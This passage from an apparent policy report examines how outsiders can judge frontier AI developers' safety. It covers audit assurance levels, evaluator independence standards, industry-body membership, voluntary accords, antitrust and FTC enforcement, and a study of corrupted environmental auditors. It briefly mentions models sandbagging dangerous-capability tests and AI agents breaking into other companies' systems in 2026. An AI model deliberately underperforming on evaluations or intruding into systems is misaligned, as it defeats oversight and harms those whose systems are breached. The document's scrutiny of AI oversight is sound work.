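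Suppose Larkfield's procedure requires a test of whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The assessor can confirm that Larkfield ran the test, recorded the score and had a manager sign the release. But the certificate does not show whether the questions were hard enough, whether the testers knew how to draw out the model's full abilities, or whether Larkfield was right about what score is acceptable. Another developer could accept twice the risk and hold the same certificate. The audit also does not establish that Larkfield's safeguards would withstand a determined attacker, because testing that requires someone to attack them.

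The certificate can still separate developers that have a working management system from those that do not. A company may well not have named a person responsible for each risk if nobody forced it to, and an outside assessor would notice. But an insurer would be wrong to assume that developers with such a system are safe and those without one are unsafe.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine the models and the company together, and to state how far anyone can rely on the result. They define four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The table summarises the levels, with their rough estimates of cost and readiness.

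| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions of a model, with some filters switched off; a little internal information | Part of the model's internal workings; safety documents, log samples, staff interviews | All models and training data; any process or decision | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections |
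| Reliance on company statements | Heavy | Conclusions rest mainly on the auditor's own evidence | The auditor verifies all material claims | The auditor allows for determined cheating |
| Scope | One system and the decisions about it | One or more systems and wider company practice | All company activities | All company activities, including computing hardware |
| Deception | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Most concealment detectable | Any material deception ruled out |
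| Cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness in January 2026 | Achievable, with early pilots done | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Possibly early 2027, with investment | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that Larkfield's model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That would catch an obvious danger, but the auditor would be relying on Larkfield's own account of how it trained the model and whether it had others. At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun a sample of Larkfield's tests, read the records of the release decision, and check that the audited model was the one customers were using. This could expose sloppy work or selective reporting of favourable results, but not a secret training run, because the auditor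 still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying.

Only the two higher levels are designed to address deliberate deception. At AAL-3, the auditor can follow major training runs as they happen and compare them with records of how the company used its computing power. But the monitoring equipment itself might be compromised, so someone who believed that Larkfield would take every opportunity to cheat would still not rely on the result when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 addresses this with several independent audit teams, physical inspections and tests for hardware tampering. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

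Assurance levels such as AAL-3 measure how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, and a high level does not mean that a company's safeguards are good. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that they are very poor. Two developers at the same level could have very different safety records, so the level is useful only alongside the auditor's conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues insist on assessing whole companies because an accurate finding about one part can mislead about the rest. A developer may run a well-controlled public chatbot alongside an internal model with far wider permissions. It may also secure its public interface but leave the servers that store its weights exposed, so a thief could run the stolen model without any of the filters the auditor approved. AAL-1 tests a model but reveals little about the company, while ISO certification examines a company's processes but does not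 test the model. An insurer that had both would still not know whether the people who released the model had followed Larkfield's procedures. AAL-2 is the first level to investigate this directly.

Only AAL-1 was feasible when the proposal appeared. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at that time. The forecast for AAL-2 may have been optimistic. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (October 2026) reported that outside evaluators' access, funding and reporting lines were all still unsettled.

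Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies or promote such assessment, so they have a stake in its growth. The lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former head of policy at OpenAI who now runs AVERI, an institute for AI auditing. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI's funders include employees of leading AI developers and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks. These ties are a reason to treat the paper's cost estimates with caution, as the authors do, but less of a reason to doubt its account of current practice, which is unflattering to their own field.

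### Third-party assessment as practised

In that account, the developer and the evaluator usually begin by negotiating a confidential contract for each outside assessment. The developer has much of the control over timing, scope and publication. Most evaluators get the same access as any customer. A few see a model before release, seldom more than a few weeks ahead, and sometimes have only days to test it. The developer may also update the model halfway through testing, which invalidates the earlier results. Developers often decline to promise that they will not train on the test questions, so a later model might do well because it was trained on them.

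Most of this work concerns models, particularly what they can do and whether they tend to deceive. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. They also found much more measurement than verification, partly because companies had made few claims specific enough to verify. For an assessor to confirm a claim about Larkfield's safeguards, Larkfield would have to replace "robust" with something like "no more than 1 in 1,000 attempts gets past this filter", and say who made the attempts and how.

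Two outside reviews are better examples. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR saw an unredacted version, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its risk assessment of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was about to release, and showed them earlier drafts. In both cases the developer invited the review and chose the reviewers.

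The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) describes safety claims about AI as resting entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected. This is overstated, since government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested models before release. But they did so with the developers' cooperation, and officials in both countries publish only part of what they learn.

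The industry's own wording leaves developers to decide when to use third-party assessments. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its member firms use them "where appropriate" to complement their internal teams. Pressure for firmer commitments grew in the late summer of 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved in ways their developers had not expected. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. One of them also claimed that staff had become afraid to talk to third parties, which OpenAI disputed. The dispute matters to evaluators because they depend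 on candid interviews with staff.

### AEF-1, a standard for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association that METR, Transluce, RAND, AVERI and four other organisations founded in December 2025, has tried to standardise how evaluators work with developers. Its first standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), applies to the evaluation and sets no requirements for the safety of the developer's models. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, payment may not depend on the findings, and evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Evaluators should also be free to choose their own methods and criteria, and the published results should state who did the work, what they had access to, and what limits applied to publication.

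An insurer reading a report that met AEF-1 would therefore learn the conditions under which evaluators examined Larkfield, which is useful because most reports omit them. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a similar template that also covers the evaluators' expertise, how they were selected and paid, and what would make the findings obsolete.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 makes evaluations captured by the industry look independent. Bak-Coleman objects that its employment check misses recent jobs at the developer, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them, and it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Nor can it stop a developer from refusing access next time. Brundage and colleagues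 acknowledge this last problem and note that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them future access.

The objections identify real ways that evaluations could be influenced, but they do not show that any particular evaluation was. In September 2026, before Bak-Coleman's criticism appeared, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had already asked for more in one respect. This open letter calls for embedded evaluators that no frontier company owns or governs and that have no other significant commercial business with one, but it is not binding. The deeper weakness is that evaluators wrote AEF-1 for themselves and no accreditation body yet decides whether an evaluator has met it, whereas accredited ISO certifiers are subject to an outside check, though a flawed one.

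### Reviews against a developer's own framework

Most frontier developers have published a safety framework, a document that states which dangerous abilities they will test their models for and what they will do if they find them. Homewood and colleagues argue for outside checks on these promises in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). In a compliance review, an independent party assesses whether the company follows its framework. An adequacy review instead assesses whether the framework is good enough to contain the risks. Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews when the paper appeared.

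Such a review has an external assessor but uses the company's own criteria. It is not certification against an external standard, because the developer can pass by promising little. If Larkfield's framework lets the chief executive waive any test, a reviewer who finds ten waived tests must report full compliance. Larkfield can also rewrite the framework before the next review. An insurer cannot use two favourable reviews to compare two developers, since each was judged against a different document.

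Compliance reviews can still catch a developer that says one thing and does another. A public framework is a commitment, and the earlier discussion of costly signals found that a commitment is credible only if somebody would notice a breach. A reviewer with access to internal records could do so. The review would be more informative if Larkfield had to finalize the framework's text before the period under review, publish every later change, and let the reviewer comment on clauses too vague to test.

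ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, but it leaves much of the content to the company seeking certification. The company must assess its risks and choose controls, but it decides which risks it will accept. Brundage and colleagues note that existing regulation also contains few substantive safety standards and generally requires only that a developer have some kind of policy. Whichever credential an outsider consults, the criteria for the most dangerous abilities of frontier models are still largely the developers' own work.

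### Whether the science can support a standard

The strongest objection to certification is that nobody yet knows how to write an external standard for what a safe model must and must not do. NIST does not expect its draft to prescribe particular methods of testing AI, because the methods are changing too fast. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), both AI companies and outside evaluators say the science is far from sufficient to ensure that systems behave as people intend. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR how hard it is to show that test results hold outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that the results become less accurate as testers move from a single model to systems of several interacting agents.

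A standard might require every model to score below 20% on a fixed set of questions about dangerous biology. A model could score 15% because it lacks the knowledge, because the testers phrased the questions badly, or because it underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The certificate would be accurate in all three cases, but it would be reassuring only in the first. Developers would also learn to pass the test whether or not their models became safer, a problem known as means-ends decoupling. A standard could spread this problem across the industry because every certified developer would miss the same risks.

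Some standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, certify processes instead of outcomes. Requirements such as a named person for each risk, or a record of every release decision, go out of date slowly, and an assessor can check them today. Certifying processes is convincing where the link between process and result is well understood. For example, requiring two people to approve every copy of a model's weights makes it harder for a single dishonest engineer to steal them. Conventional information security has mature audits for that reason, although Brundage and colleagues consider protection against attacks specific to AI much less developed. Certifying processes is less convincing for dangerous capabilities, because a developer can follow a testing process faultlessly and still get an uninformative result if the test itself is uninformative.

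If a certificate lapses whenever the model changes materially, nobody will rely on a finding about last year's system. Short validity periods also let the certifier replace a test that researchers have discredited, which reduces the danger that a standard will lock in poor methods. But repeating a bad test more often does not improve it. Frequent expiry would also raise costs for every applicant, and careful developers might give up on a certificate they had to renew with each update.

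A third reply is to state the level of assurance, so that nobody mistakes three weeks of testing for a guarantee. This deals well with an auditor's limited access and the risk of deception, but not with doubtful criteria, because the levels describe how thoroughly an auditor checked a claim. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that Larkfield's model scored 15% without establishing what the score means. The label may even do harm if people take "very high assurance" to describe the model instead of the audit. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial auditors have long had this problem. Much of the public believes that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance.

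Together, the replies support a more modest certificate than the one criticised in the objection. A certifier cannot currently justify saying that a frontier model is safe, but it could justify saying that Larkfield ran a named set of tests on the version it released, that outsiders reproduced the results, or that no single employee could copy the weights. An insurer would then have to judge how much those facts reduce the risk, and could revise that judgement as the science improved. Some improvement is under way. AISI (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in July that an international network of government bodies had completed its first guidance on best practice for outside evaluators.

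A narrow, precise statement about access controls is harder to advertise than a badge. A certifier that wants clients will therefore be tempted to let customers read more into the badge than the audit found. Certifiers could resist this by printing the scope, the level of assurance and the main exclusions on the certificate, where a customer would see them before the logo.

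## How membership of an industry body or accord works

Membership of an industry body comes with no scope statement, so if Larkfield announces that it belongs to one, an insurer has to work out from the body's rules what Larkfield did to get in and what would lead the body to expel it. The main body for frontier AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives in June 2026, still listed only those six members.

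### Who runs the Frontier Model Forum

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the American tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce. Its members fund it through fees, and a board of their representatives oversees Meserole. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each company. Four have job titles in policy or public affairs, one is Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, and one is a director at Amazon's cloud business. If Larkfield were a member, its competitors and its own representative would presumably decide whether to expel it.

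The Forum had revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million or more, so auditing all six members once would cost at least about twice the Forum's annual revenue.

The Frontier Model Forum gives itself three tasks: identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing the science of AI safety, and helping companies, governments and researchers share information. None of these involves vouching for a member, and the Forum does not claim to do so. But its *Membership* page says it wants companies with "a proven commitment to AI safety and security". A customer who reads that could reasonably take admission as a judgement that the member is careful.

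### What applicants have to show

The table sets out the published criteria and how far an outsider could check each one.

| What the applicant must do | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale | Largely, from released models and test scores |
| Acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them | Yes, by reading them |
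| Show that it reviews models for safety throughout their life, and that a review may delay or suspend a release | Seldom, unless the company announces a delay |
| Show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations | Partly, from published papers and evaluation reports |
| Commit to joining in the Forum's activities and funding its safety work for at least three years | Hardly, and it reveals little about safety |

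Safety reviews matter most to an insurer, but they are among the hardest items to check because the criteria do not require anyone to publish the evidence. A written procedure that has never stopped a release could satisfy the wording. Anyone can see whether Larkfield has published its guidelines, but weak guidelines would also meet that criterion.

All of this concerns admission. Neither the membership page nor the annual report mentions later inspections, requirements for new evidence of safety, or grounds for suspension or expulsion. The Forum may have stricter rules that it hasn't published, but an insurer cannot consider penalties it doesn't know about.

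The Forum's technical reports do not fill this gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three uses of outside assessors. They can confirm a developer's results by rerunning its tests or checking its reasoning, test the same claims with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. Some of the advice is demanding. For example, an assessor reviewing a hacking test should ask whether the exercises measure real offensive skill or only skill at solving puzzles. But the report describes approaches "used or considered by various FMF members" and sets no requirements. An insurer who read it and knew that Larkfield was a member still would not know whether Larkfield had used any of these approaches.

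### What Meta's absence and arrival told outsiders

Meta was the most prominent American developer missing from the Forum at its launch. At least one commentator took its absence as evidence that membership imposed some constraint, reasoning that Meta had stayed out because members would have to give up risky practices that it wanted to keep. This reasoning applies Spence's argument about costly signals to industry membership.

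Meta's absence from the Forum had other possible explanations. The founders might not have invited Meta, Meta might have applied and been rejected, or it might have preferred another group. Later in 2023, Meta and IBM launched their own alliance. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* noted that none of the Forum's four founders had joined it, and suggested that belonging to the Forum might explain their reluctance. Nobody took the founders' absence from that alliance as evidence that they were careless, and Meta's absence from the Forum was not much stronger evidence that Meta was.

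In *Amazon and Meta join the Frontier Model Forum to promote AI safety*, the Frontier Model Forum explained that both companies, like all members, had to show a record of building safety measures into their development process. The announcement did not mention any practice that Meta had changed. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented joining as a continuation of what the company was already doing.

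So Meta may have become more careful, the Forum may have become less strict, or Meta may have qualified from the start. According to a copy of the launch criteria on Longterm Wiki, the Forum first wanted organisations that both developed and deployed models more capable than the most advanced ones in existence. It now accepts firms that do either, and counts any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum describes this definition as intentionally more expansive. But its safety criterion became more specific. At launch it asked for a strong commitment to safety, while the later version lists guidelines, review processes and research. The change in wording does not suggest that the Forum lowered its safety requirements to admit Meta.

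An insurer that lowered its rating of Meta in 2023 because Meta was not a member would have had to raise it again when Meta joined, without learning anything about how Meta tested its models. The insurer would have done better to read the guidelines that members have to publish.

### What the accords demand

Signing an accord differs from joining an industry body because no organisation has to admit the signatory. The value of a signature depends on what the accord requires, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. The table compares four accords.

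| Accord | Main demands | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Testing before release, protection of unreleased weights, public reporting | Nobody | No formal penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A published safety framework with risk thresholds | Nobody with formal authority | No formal penalty |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, 2025 | Risk assessment, incident reporting and outside evaluation for the riskiest models | The European Commission | Possible investigation and fines under the AI Act |
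| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 2026 | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee | An auditor that the company hires | No formal penalty |

Seven companies made the first set of White House commitments in July 2023, and the White House announced eight more companies that September in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). O'Brien and Miller, who covered the July announcement, pointed out that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight but didn't specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable.

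The signatories of the Seoul commitments, made at an AI summit in May 2024, each promised to publish a framework with thresholds for severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Outsiders could see whether each company had published its framework by the deadline, a summit in France in February 2025. But each company set its own thresholds, and only its own staff would normally know whether a model had crossed one.

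The EU Code has a different legal position because it rests on a statute, the AI Act, which already imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models. A provider that signs the Code can rely on it to show compliance until the EU adopts a formal standard, while one that does not sign must show compliance another way. The Code's safety chapter covers models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Signatories commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate those models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company looked for an evaluator in good time and found none. This goes beyond the Act, which recommends outside evaluators but does not require them, according to NPR. The Commission can fine a provider that breaches the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

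Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Outsiders could learn more from this absence than from the one in 2023, because Meta gave a reason that anyone could compare with the Code's text. Meta's refusal still did not show that its models were less safe, and the company remained subject to the Act.

### The White House Accord of 2026

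The newest of the four accords followed a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a one-page document at the White House. According to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, they agreed to four layers of control:

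- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and oversees repairs

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Until those standards exist, each signatory can choose its auditor and decide what the auditor examines, so two favourable audits may not be comparable. President Trump called the pact "morally binding", but *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, found no formal enforcement mechanism.

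NPR's reporting on evaluators shows why those open details matter. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio received four. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Anthropic chose Accenture for its first partnership with embedded evaluators, although the consulting firm also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools. Neither arrangement shows that an evaluation was wrong, but without agreed terms on time and independence, a company could present either arrangement as the Accord's third layer.

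After US administration officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Outsiders should be able to tell whether a company has named an auditor, but they will learn little about the audit's quality unless somebody publishes the results.

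The list of signatories is hard to interpret for the same reason as Meta's absence from the Forum. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies belong to the Forum. Nvidia and xAI signed but do not belong. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI both signed and belong. The companies split differently over another recent declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere signed it and that Google and Meta did not. A company's absence from any of these does not show whether it was careless, disliked the politics or thought the text too weak.

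### Whether companies keep their pledges

The most direct evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored companies on the 2023 commitments using a rubric and public information. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

This is the most favorable result for membership in the AI literature so far. An insurer that knew only which companies belonged to the Forum, and guessed that those members had disclosed the most progress on their promises, would have picked the right six. Membership can be a useful signal of disclosed progress even if the Forum did not change its members.

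The result is weaker evidence that members are safe. The scoring depended on public information, so a company could score well by publishing a thin policy, or badly by not disclosing how well it guarded its weights. The Forum requires members to publish safety guidelines, so some overlap between membership and public disclosure was likely. Its members are also among the largest and richest developers, with more staff to write reports and more journalists watching them. The result only compares members with non-members, so it doesn't help a customer choose between two members, whose scores could be as far apart as 60% and 83%.

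According to the study, the design of the commitments was also to blame. The wording was often too vague for the scorers to be sure what would count as meeting a commitment, and the White House had created no way to monitor companies or inform the public. More than two years later, public information still left it highly uncertain what the companies had done. The Accord of 2026 names more concrete structures, such as an auditor and a board committee, which should make compliance easier to score, but a company could have all four layers in place and still run poor tests.

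### What membership offers that certification does not

Supporters of industry bodies can reply that membership has other uses, and that certification is slow. A formal standard takes years of committee work, whereas six companies signed the Accord less than three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. They could sign so quickly partly because they left hiring auditors and agreeing on standards for later. By contrast, the Forum had a mandate to set up information sharing from its launch in July 2023, but its members did not sign an agreement until March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working with members' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections.

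An industry body can nonetheless help competitors share information, which a certifier cannot easily do. The members' information-sharing agreement covers flaws in models, threats of theft or manipulation, and dangerous capabilities. If Larkfield discovered a phrase that switched off its safety filters, it could warn other members before attackers tried it on their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and that this has helped them improve their safety measures. Outsiders cannot confirm the benefit because the exchange is confidential.

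The best-documented use of the channel also served the members' commercial interests. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. Meserole told Congress that copied models lack the originals' safeguards, so stopping distillation does have a safety purpose. American officials also estimate that distillation costs the industry billions of dollars a year in profit. Members may be much less willing to share information about their own embarrassing mistakes than about others copying them.

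The events of 2026 suggest that information about such mistakes was not spreading well. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, observed in August that no widely adopted framework existed for confidentially sharing AI failures. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quotes this as part of the case for a new exchange, backed by more than 120 organisations, that would also collect near misses. The statement shows that most of the industry lacked a channel for sharing failures. It does not prove that the Forum's channel failed, since that channel serves only six companies and its three categories do not expressly include accidents caused by a member's own agents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* adds that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the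 AI companies and the companies they had breached.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges some of these limits. It plans to try voluntary sharing with other frontier developers. In a brief on incident response, it called for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage such sharing (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

Members also have expertise that few outsiders can match. Biosafety specialists from inside and outside the companies meet every two months in a Forum working group, which has helped produce papers on biological tests and on when a model needs stronger safeguards. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund supported by its four founders and several philanthropists. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical laboratory problems that safety teams, regulators and academics can now use. These are real contributions,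 but membership doesn't show how much each company contributed. A company that sent a junior employee to each meeting would have the same membership as the one that did most of the work. The nuclear operators' industry body sends experts to inspect members' plants, but the Forum's annual report describes no such peer review.

Finally, a club can start work before anyone has finished a standard. This is useful in a field where tests go out of date quickly, and the Forum's technical reports present their contents as emerging practice. But membership is then a poor credential, because an outsider cannot know what standard Larkfield met when it joined if the members have not agreed what counts as adequate testing. Three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, seem to see a gap as well and are planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and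 Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

### How antitrust law limits exclusion

An industry body that wanted stricter membership requirements would have to turn companies away, and antitrust law limits how competitors may do that. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court may treat members' vote to keep out a rival as such an agreement.

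Two Supreme Court cases show when excluding a company can violate antitrust law. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that the American Gas Association had refused its burner a seal of approval after biased tests influenced by competing manufacturers, and that gas utilities then would not supply gas for it. The Court held that these allegations, if true, described a violation. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative expelled a shop without a hearing. The Court declined to treat this as automatically illegal, because the cooperative might lack market power or control over anything its rivals needed to compete. Without either, a court has to weigh the expulsion's actual effects on competition.

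Suppose the Forum published a rule that members must test each model before release, found that Larkfield had broken it, heard Larkfield's side and expelled it. The Forum would probably have a good defence to a competition claim, because Larkfield could still sell its models and the Forum would have a plausible safety reason. The defence would be weaker if governments bought only from members, or if the rule suited the other members' products and not Larkfield's. The legal risk of withholding membership grows as membership becomes more valuable. A single independent certifier that does not compete with Larkfield faces less risk, because its refusal is not normally an agreement among rivals.

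Antitrust law is therefore a reason to write expulsion rules carefully, but it doesn't explain why a body would have none. It is less clear how the law applies to other kinds of cooperation. *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom, reports lawyers' warnings that courts could see coordination among the leading laboratories as a restriction of output. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that the government consider an exemption for safety work. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thinks an exemption is unnecessary. Meserole took no position on an exemption, but asked Congress for clearer guidance on what security information competitors may share.

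Some critics worry that entry requirements are meant to keep competitors out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, argued that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned companies against using safety concerns to obtain rules that exclude competitors. Their concern does not establish that leading companies have shaped the rules for their own benefit, but it gives outsiders a reason to ask whether any entry requirement makes models safer or only more expensive to build.

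### Whether regulators can enforce a pledge

The FTC also enforces consumer protection law, which can give some voluntary pledges legal force. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and it matters to their choices. The FTC does not need to prove the company meant to deceive. It has used this power against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States.

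A precise claim is much easier to enforce than a vague one. The FTC would have a strong case if Larkfield advertised that an independent auditor tests every model before release and no auditor had done so, but it would struggle to show what a promise only to develop AI responsibly meant. In the statement of December 2026, the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, but they "committed to having in place" minimum internal standards by the same date. The second promise is firmer, though it leaves each company to write its own standards. It is also harder to bring a case over a plan that a company openly abandons than over one it keeps advertising after it has stopped following it.

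Membership claims are even harder to police. If Larkfield belonged to the Forum but had quietly stopped reviewing its models, it could still truthfully say "we are a member." The FTC would have to argue that customers reasonably understood this to mean that Larkfield still met the admission criteria, and Larkfield could reply that the Forum makes no such promise. The FTC could far more easily pursue a company that falsely claimed to be a member.

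The penalty for a first deception is often modest, since the FTC usually obtains an order to stop and can seek fines if the company breaks it. But its investigators can obtain evidence that outside scorers cannot. Baker Botts reports that Ferguson has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and expects the agency to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Those records could show whether a company ran the tests it promised. However, Ferguson is also a vice-chair of the White House task force that considers how existing law applies to AI, so the same administration that sponsored the Accord would decide whether to act on a breach.

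## What happened where firms paid their own certifiers

The companies that signed the White House Accord will each choose and pay their own auditor. Many other industries use this arrangement, which economists call the auditee-pays model. It gives assessors a reason to please their clients, but theory can't show how often they give in. To find out, researchers have to establish the facts independently and compare them with what the assessors reported. They have come closest to doing this with Indian factories and American websites.

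### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires a private audit firm, which must visit in three seasons of the year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. The rules barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for filing an inaccurate report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while the visits and laboratory tests for a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

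Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly divided the plants that seemed eligible in two industrial regions, then removed those in both groups that turned out not to be. This left 233 plants under new audit rules for 2009 and 2010, and 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

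- The researchers picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within about two weeks.
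- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, and had put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found 59% of plants over the limit.

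Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up readings, because the audit readings clustered just below the limit and the back-check readings did not. The cluster alone would not prove this, since owners might clean up only as far as the law requires, or the industry might have captured the regulator and obtained a limit that most plants could just meet. In either case, however, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster.

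Across eight pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as meeting the standard. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, with the same staff and skills but different incentives, and they reported more pollution at the plants covered by the new rules. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of dust readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

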